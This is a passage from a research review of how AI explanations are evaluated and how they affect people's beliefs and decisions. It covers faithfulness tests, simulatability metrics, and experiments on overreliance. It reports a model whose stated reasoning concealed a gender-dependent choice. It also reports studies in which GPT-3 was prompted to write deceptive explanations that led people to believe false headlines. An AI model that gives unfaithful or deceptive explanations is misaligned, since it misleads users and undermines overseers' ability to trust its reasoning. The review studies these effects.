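These tests need no participants, so researchers can run them tens of thousands of times. They can also show that an explanation is misleading even when readers find it convincing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the principle that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. Many people would accept that reasoning. But when the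 researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, which even a careful reader could not have learned from the first explanation.

The tests have weaknesses too. The result depends on how the researcher decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next, so a single pair of runs proves little. Repeating the runs deals with this. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied why Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model, misread a short piece of code that returns random numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and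 "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30.

Cue tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the cue leaves nothing to test. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. Reasoning traces are also harder to test because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

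Good results on cues may not extend to anything else. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, to write reasoning that would let another model predict its answers. Scores on cues rose by 35 points, but accuracy in predicting the trained model's answers to ordinary related questions rose by only two points. The gains did not even extend to cues that argued against an answer instead of for it.

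### Counterfactual simulatability

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) treat it as faithfulness from a human reader's point of view in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A full list of a model's weights, for example, is a perfectly faithful account of how the model works, but nobody could use it to predict an answer. Counterfactual simulatability concerns predictions about new inputs, so the explanation cannot simply give away the answer.

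The measurement has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related follow-up questions, known as counterfactuals.
3. A reader who has seen the original question, answer and explanation decides whether they imply an answer to each follow-up. If they don't, the researchers drop that follow-up.
4. The researchers put the remaining follow-ups to the model and compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

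Readers must apply the explanation wherever it is relevant, even if they think it is wrong, and use ordinary knowledge to fill in what it leaves out. For example, if a model has explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers should predict that it will say pigs can, because pigs are omnivores.

Let *n* be the number of follow-ups the reader can predict, *p*ᵢ the reader's prediction for follow-up *i*, *m*ᵢ the model's actual answer, and *s*ᵢⱼ the similarity between follow-ups *i* and *j*.

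- Precision = (1 ÷ *n*) × the number of follow-ups for which *p*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ
- Generality = 1 − the average of *s*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of different follow-ups

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct. Generality is higher when the explanation supports predictions about a wide variety of questions. Chen and colleagues measured how similar the questions were in several ways, including by shared words.

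In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect another "yes" when GPT-4 is asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no". Suppose the other follow-ups concern pepperoni, ham and jazz clubs. The reader can't infer an answer about jazz clubs from the explanation, so that question is excluded. If GPT-4 says that pepperoni and ham are hard to find, the reader is right about two of the three remaining follow-ups and precision is 67%. If the three pairs of these questions have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, generality is 0.5.

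Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) on StrategyQA. Three crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying exam judged each follow-up. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Whether the models gave their reasons before or after answering made no clear difference. Plausibility, like BERTScore, was a poor guide to what readers would learn. How plausible people found the explanations had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38 with one another.

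The precision figures are hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group that predicted answers without seeing explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were equally hard, a reader who knew the right answers and assumed the models did too would have predicted about 76% of their answers without reading any explanations.

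Later studies therefore subtract a baseline. The simulatability gain is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest gain possible:

- Normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is nine points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30%. Mayne and colleagues applied this formula to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found normalised gains between 11% and 37%. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, and in most of the datasets, each follow-up changed at most two details. The predictors were all language models, and in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all of them were wrong after seeing the explanation.

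### People, with and without explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested people as well. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. They saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation. They could not query the model to check their predictions.

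Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is roughly 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' average confidence that they could work out the model's answer rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The data show a much clearer effect on confidence than on accuracy, although Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model.

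Participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. People did well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up, but they had to guess when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not covered. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would class police work as dangerous.

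Accuracy with explanations also depended on the kind of follow-up question, ranging from 40% for questions that reversed an assumption ("if there were a president instead of a king...") to 84% for those that changed a word such as "all" to "some". Researchers can therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different follow-ups.

### Comparing types of explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published by the same researchers in June 2026, compared several types of explanation using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, was used instead of human readers to predict how three small models would answer the second question in each pair. The small models were 2024 versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

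| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| A language model's fluent rewording of the influential text | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
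| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

A program searched for the influential text by altering parts of the passage and recording how the output changed. A stiff template that quoted the sentence helped far more than a fluent rewording.

Reasoning written before the answer did much better than the alternatives, which it had not done in the January study or in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by about 18. In one case, the reasoning was that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That helps to predict the response of any model that declines to answer when the passage lacks the information.

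Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only two to four percentage points, from around 34% to around 31%. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore available from another model's explanation of the same answer. The small difference may reflect models' knowledge of themselves, though Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge in a different test.

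### Four levels of correctness

None of these studies shows how much a reader's understanding depends on faithfulness, because the explanations differed in other ways too. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only faithfulness. They used a simulated classifier, so they knew exactly what determined each decision and could control how correct each explanation was.

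The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw jagged curves that the classifier had sorted into Class A or Class B. Each curve was a random line with either a peak (A) or a valley (B) added over 15% of its length. The random line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one did not stand out. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the decision. It did not show which class that part indicated, so participants had to work out the rule. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

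Each participant saw heatmaps of a single correctness level. At 100%, the highlighted region matched the true one. At 85%, 70% and 55%, the researchers shifted the region sideways so that only that percentage of it overlapped the true one. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
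| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy fell by an estimated 6.6 percentage points between 100% and 85%, but this result was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 85%. It did not drop significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more, though people were already close to guessing by then.

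Faithfulness only roughly predicted understanding in this experiment. Large losses of faithfulness removed most of what people could learn from the explanations. A difference of 15 points, which Baer and colleagues consider a plausible gap between two real explanation methods, might affect understanding a good deal or not at all, depending on where it falls on the faithfulness scale. A developer who chose the method with the slightly better faithfulness score could therefore not assume that users would understand the model better.

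Even with perfectly faithful heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 70% group, about 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than guesses.

The experiment probably shows a closer link than there would be in practice. The researchers knew the true explanation, whereas real faithfulness scores are estimates that can disagree. The task also gave people no other way to predict the classifier's answers. No group worked without a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether the worst heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right part of the curve. It also tested only highlighted regions, and written explanations may have different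 effects.

### Can a language model replace the reader?

Most evidence on simulatability now comes from language models acting as readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a model with the same architecture as the explained model to predict that model's outputs. It cites earlier work in which such prediction scores correlated with people's ratings of usefulness.

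Chen and colleagues provide the most direct support for substituting a model for human readers. On StrategyQA, GPT-4's predictions agreed with people's nearly as well as people's agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between people. For GPT-3.5 it was only 0.34. But readers in that experiment followed strict rules about what an explanation implied. In the January study, where people simply predicted what the model would do, a model reader matched their answers to yes-or-no questions only about 60% of the time.

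In the same study, explanations raised the measured accuracy of model readers far more than that of people, mostly because of how answers were scored. With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy as a reader typically rose by 20 to 40 points, compared with two points for people. The model readers could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, mainly because it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 57%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%.

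Model readers may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict a text classifier's labels, for example which occupation it would infer from a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 50%. Readers given only a description of the task and the names of the classes still scored above 70% on several datasets, so they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without seeing any of its decisions. Adding explanations usually changed little. An explanation that linked the class "dentist" to scholarship and professors scored exactly as well as one that linked it to teeth and dentistry.

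Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 0" forced the readers to use the explanations, but the best-scoring explanation then revealed the hidden name and contained no information about how the classifier worked. People, too, can ignore an explanation, answer the question themselves and assume that the model agrees. Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves to prevent this.

Changing which model reads the explanations can even reverse a result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the effect of editing a prompt. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A developer who tested them on only one model could have reached either conclusion, and would not know whether people are more like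 the weak readers or the strong ones.

Model readers are still useful for finding out whether an explanation contains information that could help someone predict the model. The gains Mayne and colleagues found are good evidence that many explanations do. So far, the only way to find out whether people will notice, understand and apply that information is to test them on the same task.

### Predictable but wrong

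A reader can predict a model's answers perfectly and still not know when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly, and if it does, the correct prediction raises the explanation's precision. A reader who knows that penguins can't fly will see that the model is wrong. One who doesn't will have learned how the model answers, but will also have picked up a false belief about birds. Simulatability gives both readers the same score.

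The chatbot in the Rome example could do equally well. From its explanation, a reader might predict that it would place Minneapolis north of London, because Minneapolis has colder winters. If it did, precision would be 100%, even though London is about six degrees further north. Being able to predict an answer is of little use to a reader deciding whether to accept it, since the answer is already on the screen. The reader needs to know whether the rule behind the answer holds in this case, which the model's consistency doesn't show.

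Baer and colleagues could not separate knowledge of the classifier's rule from knowledge of the right way to sort the curves, because their simulated classifier never made a mistake. They propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation independently, which would show whether people recognise a flawed rule when an accurate explanation describes it.

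## News headlines with honest and deceptive explanations

A reader can learn to predict an AI's answers without learning which of them are true. Researchers can test whether an explanation brings people closer to the truth by asking how strongly they believe a claim before and after reading the explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did this with news headlines in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), and deliberately gave people wrong feedback about half the time.

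The preprint reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 participants, but only about half of the ratings concern headlines. 589 people rated headlines, and about 600 rated trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) later published the headline results separately in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

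Each participant rated 20 statements on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise the rating. Of the people who rated headlines, 289 saw only a verdict ("This is true" or "This is false") and 300 saw a verdict with a short explanation. The task provided no other evidence, so they could check the feedback only against their own knowledge.

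GPT-3, a 2020 model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is true because..." or "This is false because...". They called an explanation honest if it supported the correct verdict and deceptive if it supported the wrong one. Honest explanations were not always accurate; one for a trivia item wrongly placed the femur in the lower leg. After filtering and checking the texts, the researchers had 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

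The deceptive explanations read like brief fact-checks. They did not differ significantly from the honest ones in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so a metric based on any of these would have scored the two kinds about the same.

### Scoring belief against the truth

Suppose a reader thinks a false headline has a 0.4 chance of being true, and an AI's explanation raises this to 0.6. The explanation would succeed on a measure of persuasion, because it moved her belief towards the AI's verdict. But it worsened her Brier score from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.6² = 0.36. If the headline had been true, the same change would have improved her score from 0.36 to 0.16.

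Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the reader's probabilities, before and after the feedback, that the headline is true. Let *v* be 1 if the AI calls the headline true and −1 if the AI calls it false, and let *o* be 1 if the headline is true and 0 if it is false.

- Persuasion = *v*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)
- Improvement in accuracy = (*p*₀ − *o*)² − (*p*₁ − *o*)²

Only the second formula requires the ground truth. The two formulas also give different results when an AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A reader who starts at 0.5 and always moves 0.2 towards the AI's verdict improves her Brier score by 0.16 when the AI is right and worsens it by 0.24 when the AI is wrong. Her score improves on average only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time, although the persuasion is the same in every case.

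### Ratings after each kind of feedback

The table shows average ratings of the headlines after feedback, calculated from the published regression. The Brier scores are for a reader whose beliefs match these averages and who sees equal numbers of true and false headlines. A slider rating of 1 counts as a probability of 0, and a rating of 5 counts as a probability of 1. Real scores would be somewhat worse because individuals vary around the average.

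| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 0.07 |
| Correct verdict with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 0.06 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.24 |
| Wrong verdict with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | 0.30 |

After deceptive explanations, people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones. Their score of 0.30 was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

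The verdict did most of the damage. Without explanations, ratings of false headlines were 0.71 points higher after a wrong verdict than after a correct one, and ratings of true headlines were 1.01 points lower. With explanations, these differences grew to 1.03 and 1.41 points. (For true headlines the papers quote effects of 1.72 and 0.72, but these are interaction terms in the regression, not the total effects.)

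Explanations therefore strengthened the effect of whichever verdict they accompanied. If the AI is right half the time, adding explanations worsens the average Brier score from about 0.16 to 0.18. On these figures, explanations would improve readers' beliefs only if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time, assuming people responded the same way to a more reliable AI.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. Deceptive explanations changed ratings of false headlines by an average of 0.68 points, compared with 0.39 for honest ones. For true headlines, the average change was 0.94 points with deceptive explanations and 0.54 with honest ones. The researchers suggest that novelty and emotional content may explain the difference, as they do the spread of false news.

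A simpler possibility is that honest explanations changed ratings less because people's initial ratings were already closer to the correct end of the scale. If nearly all changes were in the direction of the feedback, initial ratings must have averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. An honest explanation could then lower the rating of a false headline by only one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by three. Measured as a share of the possible change, honest explanations had more effect on false headlines (39% against 23%) and deceptive ones had more effect on true headlines (41% against 32%). The experiment is good evidence that deceptive explanations mislead people, but weak evidence that they are inherently more persuasive than honest ones.

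Explanations mattered less for trivia. A wrong verdict alone raised ratings of false statements by 1.19 points and lowered those of true statements by 1.38, relative to a correct verdict. Explanations did not significantly increase these effects. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little personal investment in trivia and will accept a verdict without being given a reason.

### Logical validity and personal traits

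An explanation is logically valid if its claims, if true, would establish the verdict. A deceptive explanation that relies on false claims can therefore be valid. Readers rated false headlines about 0.2 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines or trivia.

The researchers see this as a reason to teach logical reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Of the 11 false headlines, four had a valid deceptive explanation and seven had an invalid one. No headline had both, so the headlines with invalid explanations may simply have been less believable. Training in logic would also do little to protect readers from a valid argument based on false claims they cannot check.

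In the preprint, one text-level metric did predict the effect on readers. GPT-4, a 2023 model, estimated how strongly the public would think each explanation's claims supported its verdict. Deceptive explanations with higher scores raised belief in false headlines more. A developer who chose explanations by this score would have picked the most misleading ones.

People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback. Those who trusted the AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts, but explanations did not significantly increase this difference. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the headline's topic. However, participants rated their trust after the whole task and their knowledge after seeing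 the feedback, so agreeing with the AI may have made them trust it more, and a detailed explanation may have made them feel better informed.

These results come from GPT-3, and today's far stronger models could presumably write more convincing explanations. The researchers told GPT-3 to argue for wrong verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how often an AI would mislead people who asked it an ordinary question. Each reader saw an argument for only one verdict, whereas debates and contrasting explanations present both sides.

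### Stronger beliefs without a change of side

After a deceptive explanation, people rated false headlines 2.64 on average, still below the midpoint of 3. A study that recorded only whether people called a headline true or false could have missed much of the effect. Such a measure could also miss the change in the Rome example, where the reader's Brier score more than doubled although she favored the same answer throughout.

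In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured whether people switched sides separately from how much the strength of their beliefs changed. The 304 participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading a language model's response to each. They were told not to look anything up. The AI was always right about the factual claims, and the share of these that people judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%.

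| Change after reading the AI's response | Share of all judgments |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Became surer of a view the AI shared | 28.7% |
| Became less sure of a view the AI opposed | 9.0% |
| No change | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's view | 19.3% |

In 37.7% of judgments, people moved towards the AI's view without changing sides, nearly twice the share in which they switched. Some people who moved away from the AI's view had misunderstood its response. When Wu and colleagues reclassified the judgments by what participants thought the AI had argued, the share that moved away fell to 12.2%.

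The researchers also varied the tone of the responses. Beliefs moved towards the AI's view by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses ("I'm not sure"), 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones ("undoubtedly"). Both neutral and emphatic responses shifted beliefs significantly more than hedged ones, but only neutral responses produced significantly more changes of side. Counting only changes of side would therefore have shown no clear effect of emphatic wording, even though it changed how strongly people held their beliefs.

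Responses with more facts, statistics and citations increased both changes of side and changes in how strongly people held their views. The AI was always right, so this was useful for the factual claims, but the experiment cannot show whether the extra detail would help people recognise a wrong answer or make them more likely to believe it.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Participants in that experiment could not leave the slider at 50%, so they had to take a side. Danry and colleagues allowed the midpoint, but a rating of 3 could mean that someone either found the evidence balanced or had no idea. Neither experiment directly measured suspended judgement, which is declining to answer because one does not know.

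*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any question. Some could consult StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong. They did not record whether participants also looked for answers elsewhere.

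In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two published figures. People in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

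| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, paid | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, paid | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Access to AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers. Some wrong answers replaced correct ones, but most replaced "I don't know". A study that required an answer to every question would have recorded people who switched from "I don't know" to a wrong answer as wrong both with and without AI, and would have missed that they went from knowing they didn't know to believing something false.

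The payment rule is also a simple way to score suspended judgement. Someone with a chance *q* of being right can expect to gain *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 units by answering, so answering raises expected earnings only if *q* is above 50%. Under this rule, the paid participants lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Payment made people somewhat less willing to consult the AI, but those with access to it still declined to answer far less often than those without. In the fifth experiment, showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

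The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions people answered correctly. With AI, it was 75.9, although people answered only 10% correctly.

The participants received brief advice without explanations, so the experiments don't show whether giving reasons would make people even less willing to say "I don't know". They also don't show that consulting an AI is usually a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, and it makes sense to say "I don't know" less often with a reliable adviser. The researchers did not test whether people would say it more often if they knew how unreliable the AI was on questions like these.

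### Lasting beliefs and lasting skills

A rating taken immediately after an explanation doesn't show whether the person has become better at judging other claims, or whether the new belief will last. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Follow-up work found that the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting factual evidence.

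Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to judge new claims. Their 67 participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without help. The researchers had already removed the items that the system misclassified, so it was arguing for the correct answer.

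| Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|
| After discussing an item with the AI | 21.3 points higher on average than before the discussion |
| On items at the start of a session, without help | 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (not significant) |
| On new items after the AI discussions, without help | 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 |

Participants who were initially wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and a study that measured only that would have reported a success. But three sessions produced no sign of a lasting skill. The 95% confidence interval for the change in performance at the start of week 4 ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so a substantial improvement is unlikely.

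The researchers also suggest that using AI may erode people's ability to detect misinformation, but this is much less certain. The significant decline appeared only at the end of sessions, when people may have been tired or used to relying on the AI. It came almost entirely from participants increasingly accepting fake items as real. No comparison group judged the same items over four weeks without AI, so boredom with the task could also have contributed.

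The conversations aimed to correct beliefs about particular items. Knowing why one photograph is fake may not help people much in judging the next one. They may learn more from explanations that give a rule for later cases, as the useful ones in the Social Security experiment did.

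## Explanations as decision aids

Many AI systems advise people who make the final decision, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a judge deciding on bail. Unlike the people who rated headlines, they can usually examine the case and form their own view. Developers hope that explanations will help decision-makers notice when the AI is wrong. If so, a person and an AI together could do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

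In an early experiment on fake hotel reviews, help from an AI that gave explanations raised people's accuracy from 51% to 75%, but the AI alone scored 87%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight experiments of this kind. None showed complementary performance, in which people working with an AI do better than either would alone. They therefore ran their own experiment with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants.

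### Explanations compared with a confidence score

The experiment had 1,626 crowdworkers and three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition.

| Task | Decisions per person | AI's accuracy | Unaided accuracy in a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a beer review is positive | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Judge whether an Amazon book review is positive | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| Answer LSAT questions with four options | 20 | 65% | 67% |

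The advice came from versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than today's. Participants could read the whole review or question, so they could check the advice, and they found out after each decision whether they had been right. On the review tasks, they could earn an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by always following the AI.

Each person worked in one of these conditions:

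- no AI
- the AI's answer and its confidence
- the same, with an explanation of the AI's answer
- the same, with explanations of the AI's two most likely answers
- an "adaptive" version that explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not

For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Another group saw adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand. No automatic method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers condensed explanations from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style.

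On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% alone, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. On every task, every group with AI help was more accurate than both people alone and the AI alone. But no type of explanation was significantly better than confidence alone. On beer reviews, people who also saw an explanation scored 88%. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the explanation that runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point, so the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit. The hand-picked highlights did not significantly improve accuracy either, though 70% of the people who saw them on beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

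The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more likely to agree with it either way. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer explained were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less.

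Confidence was also a hard baseline to beat. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made only one mistake among the 25 it was most confident about and seven among the rest. If someone accepted the AI's answers on the confident half and judged the other half alone, with the usual 82% accuracy for beer reviews, they would score 89%, the same as people who saw the confidence score. This is a rough calculation, because reviews that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too. To improve on that score, explanations had to add something that confidence didn't, and few people used them in a way that could. In the comments the researchers analysed, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

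### Trust, prediction and decisions

Choosing a design by participants' ratings would have led to the wrong choice in another experiment too. Buçinca and colleagues asked 65 people to make decisions about the fat content of meals, half with lists of ingredients and half with pictures of similar meals. The participants preferred the lists but caught more of the simulated AI's errors with the pictures. Because the decisions were yes or no, readers can also calculate the acceptance rates from the published accuracy figures.

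| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*H*) | 78% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*, overreliance) | 37% | 52% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Acceptance bias (*c*) | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

A developer who chose based on trust would have picked the ingredient lists, but people who saw those lists accepted more than half of the AI's mistakes. Testing simulatability would not have helped the developer choose, because other participants, who only had to predict the AI's decisions, were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation. This prediction test is a proxy task, meaning it stands in for the real decision. It forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can ignore it.

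Interviews support this reading. The researchers asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people did in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy, from 68% with the AI's answer alone to 74%. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people could have done as well by accepting all its answers. The improvement had a p-value of .02, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the group without explanations had only 19 people and the test treated each person's 24 answers as independent.

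### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance results from people choosing how much effort to spend. Someone who receives advice can accept it, do the task alone, or check the explanation. Accepting the advice takes the least effort. People will check only if an explanation makes checking easy enough that the chance of catching an error is worth the effort.

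A little algebra shows what follows from this. Let *b* be the value of a right answer, *a* the chance that the AI is right, *s* the effort of solving the task and *v* the effort of checking the explanation, all in the same units. Suppose that people who solve the task always get it right, and that checking always exposes a wrong answer, after which they solve the task themselves. The expected values are:

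- Accept = *ab*
- Solve = *b* − *s*
- Check = *b* − *v* − (1 − *a*)*s*

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents. Accepting the AI's answer is then worth 40 cents on average. If solving the task costs 5 cents of effort, solving it is worth 45 cents, so people do it themselves and avoid the AI's mistakes even without an explanation. If solving costs 20 cents, it is worth 30 cents, and people who see only the AI's answer will accept it. An explanation that costs 3 cents to check changes this, because checking it and solving the task only when the AI is wrong is worth 43 cents on average. If checking costs 10 cents, this is worth only 36 cents, so people will still accept the answer. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance only when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

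Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was the path to that exit, highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by checking the path.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right...") were harder to follow and did not reduce overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone. When the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also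 reduced overreliance, with or without an explanation.

In the last experiment, people could give up some of their pay to see the explanation, and they gave up the most when it saved them the most work in checking the answer. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

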